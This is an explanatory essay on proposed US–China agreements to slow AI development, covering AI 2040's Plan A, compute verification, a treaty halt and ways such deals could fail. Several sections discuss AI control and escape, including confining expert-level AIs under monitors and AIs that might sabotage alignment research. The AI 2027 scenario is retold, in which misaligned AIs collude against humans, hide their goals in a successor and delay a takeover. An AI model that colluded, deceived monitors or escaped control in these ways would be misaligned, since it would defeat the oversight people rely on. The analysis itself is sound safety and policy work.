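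American companies have begun to share measurements without any agreement. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of his company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A lower loss means better predictions. He suggested that each developer promise not to go below a common limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

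Each company can now see how fast the other has been improving, although the measure misses whatever models learn in later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could also cheat by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being just as dangerous. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing.

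### Are these steps enough?

The best argument that AI couldn't be made safe without an agreement is that there wouldn't be enough time. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and the United States' lead is much shorter than that. Kokotajlo also expects a long delay, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its faults, so researchers can't simply test, fix and test again. They may also have to stop and retrain several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone, though aligned AI researchers might finish in a few years.

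If making AI safe takes five years, a one-year lead over China is too short, however cleverly it is used. Selling safer products won't make up the difference if buyers can't see the faults. Better defences would still leave the most capable AI uncontrolled. Sabotage might hold everyone back, but only under a constant threat of war. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI conclude that a coalition led by the United States and China has to halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely.

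Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and he wants the car to stop. Even if superintelligence were six model generations away, six waits would total only 84 days.

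The reply is that nobody knows how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", and he has promised to stop if he ever comes to believe that safe AI is impossible. Strict American rules might be enough without China if alignment needs an extra year, but not if it needs ten. Neither side has measured how much time alignment needs, and Amodei should support his confidence better, since a company could wrongly believe it had made its AI safe.

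States may also never agree a treaty. *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, so a country that relied on a deal would probably not get one. Reducing the risk from 75% to 40% would be worth a great deal, even though 40% is still appalling.

Lifland's plan uses the lead for both purposes. He would pause American AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would restart only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. If the lead were a year and talks failed after eight months, four months of further delay would remain before China caught up, but safety researchers would also have had those eight months to work.

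## What would a US–China agreement to slow AI involve?

The most detailed answer so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it assumes American leaders make only good decisions, while everybody else behaves as the writers think they really would, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The scenario therefore tests whether a deal could work if Washington wanted one, but it isn't evidence that Washington will want one.

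### Why both governments sign

In the story summarised in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. After a series of alarming new models, officials believe they are losing control of events, but their analysts keep warning that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. In 2029 the president proposes that the two countries slow down together.

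China's leaders agree partly because they also worry about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI. They are behind in the race, so a deal that stops the United States from pulling further ahead improves their position. They also fear what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of the plan, questions whether Beijing would feel so threatened. The reviewer estimates that China is about eight months behind in AI models but ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A rising power may not believe that a rival's lead of a few months in one technology could ruin it. One of the plan's authors accepted that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but replied that it would strengthen America's, because the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That is true, but fear of falling behind can't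 persuade both governments to sign unless each believes it is losing, so otherwise the leader would have to sign out of fear of AI itself.

### Four principles

Nobody trains a new model for the rest of 2029. Companies go on serving customers with the models they already have while the two governments count chips, and by the end of the year most countries have joined what the story calls the Consortium. Research starts again in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explains in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce:

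1. Buy time. AI keeps improving every year, but governments prevent an intelligence explosion.
2. Total research transparency. Companies publish almost everything about how they train AI, while customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods, or a model that somebody has trained to be secretly loyal to its makers.
3. Diffuse AI broadly. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly.
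4. Make progress reversible. AI improves mainly through bigger data centres, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Each country also builds its new data centres where its rival could seize or destroy them if the deal collapsed.

Each government regulates its own companies, and both raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.

Publishing the recipes for frontier AI is meant to slow progress because companies will spend less on discoveries that their competitors get for free, as Gan's model of openness also predicts. But publication probably isn't enough on its own. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a podcaster who interviewed Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, reports that Dean agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

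Another reader would rather restrict knowledge of advanced methods to vetted researchers and keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories, and American officials in Chinese ones. A third objected that if the researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could use it in secret.

### Finding the chips

Chips would be easier for an agreement on AI to track than algorithms, which can't be counted reliably. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that large clusters of chips are detectable, that governments can restrict access to them, and that inspectors can measure them.

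The plan begins with new chips. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and station inspectors in the factories. Alexander calls this easy, which may be true technically, but it is harder politically because many of the most advanced factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. According to Hamamoto, the policy commentator Séb Krier complained that the scenario gave Taiwan too little attention.

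Existing chips take longer to find. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800. They check buyers' declarations against the sales that chipmakers report. They cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smuggling and retired chips. Inspectors find half of the missing chips using satellite pictures, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

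Alexander says the group expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips and assumes the worst about the other 1.5%. In the scenario's main text, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Both numbers are estimates for a search that nobody has tried. Inspectors could check them only against sales records, which are least reliable for the chips that somebody wanted to hide.

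The owners then move nearly all their chips into licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other country can visit.

### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors also have to find out whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, without learning company secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design that starts with taps that record the traffic on a data centre's network. The operator gives inspectors a hash of the records, so it can't alter them later. Inspectors then choose some records at random, and the operator's declared work is rerun on computers cut off from any network. If the results don't match the records, the chips were doing something else.

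Checking a random sample of the records makes this practical. If 1% of the records concealed forbidden training, and rerunning a false record always exposed it, a sample of 300 would catch at least one 95% of the time. The sample would miss training on chips that the taps didn't cover, which is why the search for hidden chips matters so much.

Nobody could have installed such a system in 2026 because it required devices that were not yet available, including tamper-proof network taps, kits to restrict an existing data centre to serving customers, and tools for auditing private data without revealing it. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a slightly more cautious estimate of "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Its scheme requires single-purpose checking hardware inside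 data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks. The paper also predicts severe difficulties in checking AI inside weapons, so a deal on data centres might not cover military drones.

Cost is a smaller problem. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later devices would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

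### Could a secret project win?

The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its chips and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, the secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. In one version of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

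An algorithm that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 100 would change that, because those 500,000 chips could then do the work of 50 million. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader raised a similar worry about a secret attempt to copy the design of the brain. The reply was that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than frontier systems have been rare. That is a fair argument about any single year, but the deal has to last for more than ten, and by then AI will be doing much of the research. The project could also read everything that other laboratories publish. The plan limits progress in algorithms partly for this reason, and describes this part of its model as quite uncertain.

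The estimate implies a deadline for the deal. Alexander adds that chips and algorithms will keep improving anyway, and that an agreement between rivals who don't trust each other becomes impossible once a university's computers can train dangerous AI.

### The pause and the handover

AI matches the top human experts in every field by 2035, and the Consortium stops there. Its members don't assume that these systems are aligned, so they rely on confinement, using methods that wouldn't hold a superintelligence. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search visitors for memory sticks. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Human experts constantly test the defences, as do AIs that pretend to be misaligned, and developers keep the models' reasoning readable. Researchers also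 create some genuinely misaligned AIs under very tight control to see what they do.

The captive AIs then work on alignment. They might sabotage the research, so the first task is to get enough honest work out of them to make the next AIs more trustworthy. Kokotajlo hopes they could finish in a few years, assuming there are a billion of them, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person. If they don't finish, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

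In 2040 the governments are confident enough to give aligned AIs the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. Development of superintelligence resumes soon afterwards. Alexander says the date is "just for narrative flow" and that the world should wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advise it.

Daily life keeps changing quickly in the meantime. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute compared to "science fantasy". By 2038 fewer than one American adult in five has a job, and a dividend from permit fees for compute and robots supports the rest. American presidents would have to defend the deal while most voters were losing their jobs. If the growth didn't arrive, they would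 have to defend it without the money for the dividend.

### The authors' own odds

Rodriguez and Cox report a 5–20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" will be adopted. According to Hamamoto, the scenario's supplement comparing the plans gives a range of 3–15% across five authors for Plan A itself. The looser wording probably explains the higher range, so 3–15% is the better estimate for the deal described here.

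The supplement also rates the alternatives. The table's middle three columns show Lifland's median estimates if the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, and the last column shows the five authors' range.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
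| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety (physical attacks included) | 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic rules | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other four. The people who designed the plan also graded it, so readers may want to discount its advantage.

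If the numbers are taken at face value, moving ten percentage points of probability from a race to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 4.7 points, while moving them to domestic rules would raise it by 2 points. Domestic rules would therefore be the better goal for a campaigner if they are more than about 2.4 times as easy to bring about.

Even a successful deal leaves a lot of danger. Kokotajlo gives Plan A roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe and compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". The individual authors put the chance of a misaligned takeover under the plan at 19% to 30%. His figure may be lower because he doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

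### A halt instead of a slowdown

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt AI progress, potentially for decades, until it can continue safely. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so companies couldn't train another model on that scale, though they could keep using R1.

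Better algorithms would weaken such a limit. If training became twice as efficient every year, then after ten years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what 10^25 does now, ten times the limit. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and listening to whistleblowers. Under Plan A, companies would publish much of the research that this treaty would forbid.

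The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the members would disrupt a superintelligence project if they had to. Scher and his co-authors insist that the treaty be enforced worldwide because they think a deal between only two countries would fail within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up. They believe the treaty would have been technically workable if governments had adopted it in 2025, but acknowledge that the political will didn't exist.

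*AI 2040* includes a similar option, Plan S. A new president seeks a worldwide moratorium, arguing that nobody should build a god, and China agrees. Companies keep running existing models, and customers get about twice as much use out of them because training no longer takes up chips. Secret projects appear in many places, but AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold.

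The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but says Plan S, a shutdown, might be better because it is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who know little about AI are less likely to ruin it. The group still prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse "within a decade or so". By then, alignment researchers would have had only today's models to study, so the new race would start with less progress on safety.

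One reader suggested destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them to make the halt last. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another. One of the plan's authors thought this could be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects, because 100,000 hidden chips would be a much bigger advantage in a world that had given up advanced chips.

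The choice between Plan A and a halt depends mainly on how long a deal would last and how hard alignment is. If rivals can cooperate for ten years and expert-level AIs can solve alignment in that time, Plan A offers more than a halt. If alignment takes 40 years, Plan A will probably collapse first, with dozens of companies already owning expert-level AI. A failed halt would at least leave the world further from superintelligence.

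### Objections to the deal

The United States would give up more than China, because its companies would publish the methods that keep them ahead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose. Plan A partly compensates the United States by giving it 35% of the world's compute and robots, compared with 20% for China. But that makes the deal less attractive to China, which would have the same knowledge as the United States but less power.

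The reviewer mainly objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve it, but American regulators object because tests done before release would no longer show what the AI could do. The US president phones Xi Jinping, and they threaten and shout at each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. The reviewer argues that countries make agreements to avoid settling matters by strength, and that they won't put their data centres within a rival's reach before they know the rules.

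A Plan A author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thinks open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That is probably right, but it doesn't answer the worry about getting countries to sign. The reviewer suspects that any tie-breaking rule acceptable to Washington would be unacceptable to Beijing. New START had a standing commission for disputes, but it applied fixed limits on warheads, whereas the Consortium would have to keep judging technology that didn't exist when its members joined.

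Regulators may also be too slow to keep up with new training methods. One reader of the plan imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model subtly smarter. The American agency has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because of environmental concerns about data centres. By the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. The reader doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and trusts governments more to regulate physical things such as chips and factories. One hope behind the plan is that trustworthy AI advisers will have improved government by then. The reader doesn't expect AI assistants to fix a dysfunctional agency, and neither side has much evidence, because no agency has had such help yet.

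The remaining 45% of compute and robots goes to other countries, mainly nuclear powers and those with data centres or chip industries. In 2032 the dividend is $45,000 for each American adult and averages $1,200 for people elsewhere. The plan presents this as "a concession to political reality", not as fair. Alexander describes the smaller members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". When a reader argued that the powers in charge would keep everything for themselves, one of the plan's authors answered that several governments, some of them democratic, would be "way less bad than a single global dictator". Even so, a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a chip industry might see little reason to help with inspections.

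### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that Washington would benefit from learning about Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to talk even for people who don't expect a deal. *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) described the meeting then in preparation as the first official dialogue on AI under President Trump. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called these exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

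The main results came that month, when Xi visited Washington. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to statements from both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

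The White House calls the first of these the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but it isn't necessarily about machines far smarter than people, because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Xi agreed to the new name, but the Chinese government's statement still says "AI".

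In late October, officials were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI one of the results of a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The September commitments are much smaller than the first step of Plan A, because a government can exchange views and answer a hotline without declaring any chips, admitting inspectors or stopping a training run.

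The AI Futures Project's one-page summary for policymakers, also from September, recommends steps the United States could take before any deal, including tracking compute, hiring more AI experts into government and paying for research on verification. The research is the most urgent if Alexander's estimate of one to two years for the monitoring devices is right. A president who wanted to propose a deal in early 2029 would need engineers to start on the devices in 2027, or sooner if the work takes longer than Alexander expects.

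## How could cooperation between states still end badly?

A deal between the United States and China could collapse. It could last, but the AI it permits could turn out to be misaligned. It could keep AI under control but leave too much power with the people who run it. Or it could hold AI back for so long that people die of things AI would have prevented. Supporters of racing can cite all four dangers, but racing would avoid only some of them.

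### The agreement collapses

A deal on AI can break down for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gives the example of a war over Taiwan during which both countries stop publishing what their data centres are doing. Each then fears that the other is racing, so it starts racing too.

If a deal collapsed, the new race could be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Tom Davidson explains why in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 essay on the deal in *AI 2040*. From about 2030, that deal holds back algorithms and training methods, but companies keep building data centres. The world's compute grows about fivefold a year at first, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033. It then grows more slowly, rising another 100-fold by 2040.

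The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A breakdown in 2033 would come after a hundredfold rise, or two tenfold rises, so the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040, after four tenfold rises, it would be 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

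| Deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion | Length if a tenth of the year can't be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 37 days |

The last column allows for the objection to Davidson's figures that some research steps can't be sped up. If researchers must wait a week to learn whether a change worked, extra chips won't shorten the wait. If such waits take up a tenth of the original year, they still last about 36 days however fast everything else goes, so the explosion in 2040 is only about ten times faster than in 2030.

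The AI Futures Project's estimate already allows for some bottlenecks, since ten times the compute gives only five times the speed. But Davidson applies the same ratio four times in a row, and fixed delays that hardly matter at first could take up most of the time by the end. Nobody knows how long those delays are. Even 37 days would leave governments little time to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

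Unused algorithms would pile up as well. The Consortium decides which published discoveries are too dangerous to use, so a country that left could apply all the banned methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. A government that thought any of them might secretly reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to start one first.

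Davidson points out that how much the risk of collapse matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. A pessimist might put the risk of disaster at 75% in a race, 15% under a deal that lasts and 90% if the deal collapses, and so should want the deal unless it is more than 80% likely to collapse. An optimist might expect a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion in an ordinary race, and put the risk at 10% in a race, 5% under a deal that lasts and 50% if it collapses. The optimist should want the deal only if its chance of collapse is below about 11%.

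### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040*'s remedy is to ensure that the extra compute is destroyed if the deal ends. The plan is called mutually assured compute destruction, after mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back.

In the scenario, each country builds its new data centres within its rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada. The new chips stop working unless they keep receiving a coded message from the rival. If the deal breaks down, either country can stop sending the codes or send troops to seize the buildings. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before the troops could take them. Both countries would then lose the chips without anyone firing missiles at data centres outside Washington. Each country also keeps some chips in storage,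 in proportion to what it owned before the deal, so the balance of compute would return roughly to where it started.

Davidson doubts that this would work, partly because an intelligence explosion might take only days and inspectors might need several days to spot it. The cheating country could also copy its new model and methods to a safe place before it lost its data centres. And it might have millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere train their AIs to refuse such work.

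Kokotajlo's answer is that data centres would continuously publish records of their research, so rival companies, foreign governments and academics could all see a dangerous project as it began. This is much better than monthly inspections, but it doesn't help if the cheating country can falsify the records.

Davidson also has doubts about speed, since a country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown codes and prepare to fly in troops to defend its data centres. Banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres might help. A third power, such as Europe, would complicate matters further if it caught up. Some of Europe's data centres might be within America's reach and others within China's. The United States would then depend on China to help stop a European project, and could do nothing if China and Europe worked together.

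Davidson worries most about whether anyone would choose to destroy the data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation protects a country that hasn't attacked, but here it would protect the country that had cheated. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. Destroying the American ones wouldn't help China win, because its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. China owned so little compute before the deal that it would have little left.

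The damage would also go well beyond data centres. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, China would have to destroy American chip factories and the robots that could build more of them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Companies would lobby much harder against allowing this destruction.

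Kokotajlo agrees that destroying a rival's compute would be enormously costly, and he wants it to be, because otherwise governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He expects them to do it only to prevent something they fear more than that cost.

Kokotajlo also concedes that a country might get away with calling the others' bluff. In his example, a new American president is keen on AI, and companies that have made real progress on alignment announce that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but don't think disaster is likely enough to justify wrecking their own economies. The United States goes ahead, and the others hope for the best. He thinks even this would be better than the present situation, because researchers would have had several more years to study the problem, and the other governments would have acted if the danger had seemed great enough.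 The second reason is reassuring only if those governments have judged the danger correctly.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that somebody might destroy the compute for the wrong reason. A country whose economy depended less on AI than its rival's could gain by destroying both countries' chips, and an unstable president might do it on impulse. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but no signal is as clear for an intelligence explosion, so leaders would have to rely on experts who disagree.

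Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then ruin much of the world's economy before anyone had time to check it.

### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson would rather start by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, the rivals would need years of construction to amass large amounts of compute. It would also be easier to change course, because governments could lift the ban later but would be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres they had already built.

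Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers his group's version for several reasons. One is that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Another is that a bigger version of a familiar model adds only a little risk, while existing alignment methods might all fail on a new kind of model. Spare compute can also be used to make AI safer. Suppose a model that reasons in readable English needs ten times as much compute as one that reasons in unreadable lists of numbers. A country that was still building data centres could have enough compute for the readable model within a year or two, but under a freeze, switching to that model would slow the country's work tenfold.

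A freeze on hardware doesn't stop AI from improving either. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, gives the example in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* of a model that may have cost around $43,000 to train, when training an equivalent one now costs about $73. At that rate, existing data centres could run much more capable systems, so governments would have to regulate algorithms as well. A reader of Davidson's essay at Forethought objects that software progress is also less predictable, because somebody might invent a system that learns from far less data.

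Davidson acknowledges that better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and isn't sure which approach is safer. The argument for starting with a freeze is strongest if governments doubt they would ever be willing to destroy their own economies.

Davidson also fears that a failed deal would help China, which would have gained compute and published American algorithms. Kokotajlo replies that the United States keeps more compute than China throughout, and that Chinese spies are probably getting the algorithms already. Davidson still thinks the deal reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

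Racing would avoid the collapse of a deal only because there would be no deal. The intelligence explosion would start immediately, with less compute than if a deal broke down later, but also with less knowledge of how to align AI.

### The agreement holds, but the AI is misaligned

Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the deal is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. He thinks this is most likely in the early years, while the regulators are still learning.

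Suppose that in 2031 a company trains a model that has a hidden flaw but behaves perfectly in every test. American regulators approve it, and Chinese regulators study the published records and agree. Within months, companies in a dozen countries have copied the method. All of them are now running models with the same flaw, even though nobody has cheated.

Openness would make such a mistake less likely, because a rival company has a strong reason to look for faults, but it would also help an undetected fault spread. Racing wouldn't solve this problem, because companies would judge their own models with less time and fewer outside critics.

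In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs arrange the peace themselves. In early 2028 China's AI, DeepCent-2, works out what America's Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against humans, and then persuade both countries to build up their arms.

In 2029 the two AIs propose a way out. They would replace themselves with a new AI, Consensus-1, and design it to want America and China to flourish. They design it together, along with the hardware it runs on. The United States replaces Agent-5 on all its chips in a public ceremony, under international monitoring.

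The monitoring can show that the chips are running Consensus-1, but it can't reveal the goals Consensus-1 inherited from both misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 spends months curing diseases and ending poverty, so most people conclude that alignment has been solved. It delays its takeover because gaining more power first makes success more certain.

Refusing this treaty wouldn't have saved anyone, because humans had already lost control and the AIs could have fought each other or continued to conspire in secret.

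Late agreements are also common in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. In about four of roughly 100 games, governments shut down most of the world's data centres and began planning a safer way to proceed, but only after a rogue AI had escaped. When these games ran out of time, the AI was hiding on people's laptops, and at least one government had a secret AI project.

If humans had solved alignment first, an AI like Consensus-1 could make a treaty unusually strong. *AI 2027* describes how two countries that don't trust each other could gradually replace their old systems with an AI bound to obey their treaty. If one country broke the agreement when the switch was 30% complete, it would have to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own systems that were loyal to the treaty.

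*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, expects AI to help enforce the deal as the technology improves, especially if lie detection starts to work well on people. It is less convinced by the plan's idea of bargaining with misaligned AIs as a third line of defence, because the AIs of 2035 may not keep their word, or may change too much between versions for a later one to honour an earlier one's promise.

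### The agreement concentrates power

In another exercise that Kokotajlo describes, the AIs were aligned, but cooperation between the American president and Xi Jinping was a disaster for everyone else. The president used the AIs to become a dictator and then agreed with Xi to divide the world between the two of them. European countries and many Americans tried to stop this, apparently without much success.

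Joint control of chips could make such an outcome easier. If companies can sell chips only to licensed customers, and nearly all work depends on AI, a government can cripple a business, a newspaper or an opposition party by refusing it a licence.

Monitoring creates a similar danger. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan gives governments physical access to almost all use of AI. It allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalents to run AI with no promise to delete customers' conversations, but only 100,000, one-millionth as many, to run it for consumers with a full promise to delete them. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid the monitoring by running a good model on their own computers. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found real-time monitoring by the American and Chinese governments at least as frightening as superintelligence.

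Governments can already demand records from AI companies, but a company can object. Direct access to the hardware would remove that obstacle. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work without its ban on open-weight models and with much more private use. Without the ban, though, terrorists would probably use such models to engineer a pandemic eventually. The author hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

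A closed group of governments could also change the rules in its own favour. A commenter on the same review argues that every plan for sharing power has a slightly different version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they will always prefer that version. The US and Chinese governments might follow every rule about dangerous AI and quietly drop the ones about privacy. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a similar concern about safety measures that reduce competition between AI providers or limit access to a "blessed few".

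Kokotajlo says people often misread Plan A as a proposal for a global regulator. The table lists some of the protections he favours and the problems they leave unsolved.

| Danger | Design choice | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler orders a company to make its AI secretly loyal | Companies publish how they train their AIs | People may see the order and be unable to stop it |
| One country or company dominates | Several companies in several countries reach the same level | Their leaders may conspire |
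| Officials read private conversations | An auditing program answers one question about the data, then deletes itself | The technology isn't ready, and a government could abandon it |
| A president abuses the power to regulate AI | A court or congressional committee oversees the president's decisions | The president may ignore or control the overseers |

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that these measures would stop a president determined to become a dictator. He argues that racing is worse, because in an intelligence explosion a company six months ahead might gain enough power to dominate everyone else. If he is right about the explosion, even an intrusive deal could leave power more widely shared than a race would. Without an explosion, ordinary competition would probably protect people better than a system that gives two governments access to nearly every AI conversation.

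### The agreement lasts too long

A successful slowdown also delays the good that advanced AI could do. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists dangers that AI might help prevent, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might not recognise. As safety work continues, the risk from AI falls, but the chance that one of these other disasters has already happened keeps rising, so eventually another year of waiting does more harm than good.

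Suppose that building superintelligence today carried a 40% risk of disaster, and that every five years of safety work halved that risk. Suppose also that other dangers had a 0.2% chance of destroying civilisation each year, and that superintelligence would end them. The best time to build it would then be in about 24 years, or in about 13 if the other dangers had a 1% chance each year. Alexander thinks such considerations allow a delay of decades but not centuries.

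This objection is stronger against a complete halt than against Plan A, which pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Such systems could still develop drugs and strengthen defences against pandemics. During a 50-year halt, people would have only the models they already had when it began.

A delay can also do very little to improve safety. In one exercise, governments restricted compute but could not see how it was being used, so they kept the limits very tight. Few researchers could work with advanced AI, and after a couple of years they had learned little about alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits and raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening roughly twice.

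About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of just over eight billion, so a year's delay in building superintelligence would mean at most about 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. Racing would avoid those deaths if the AI turned out to be safe. But the delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.
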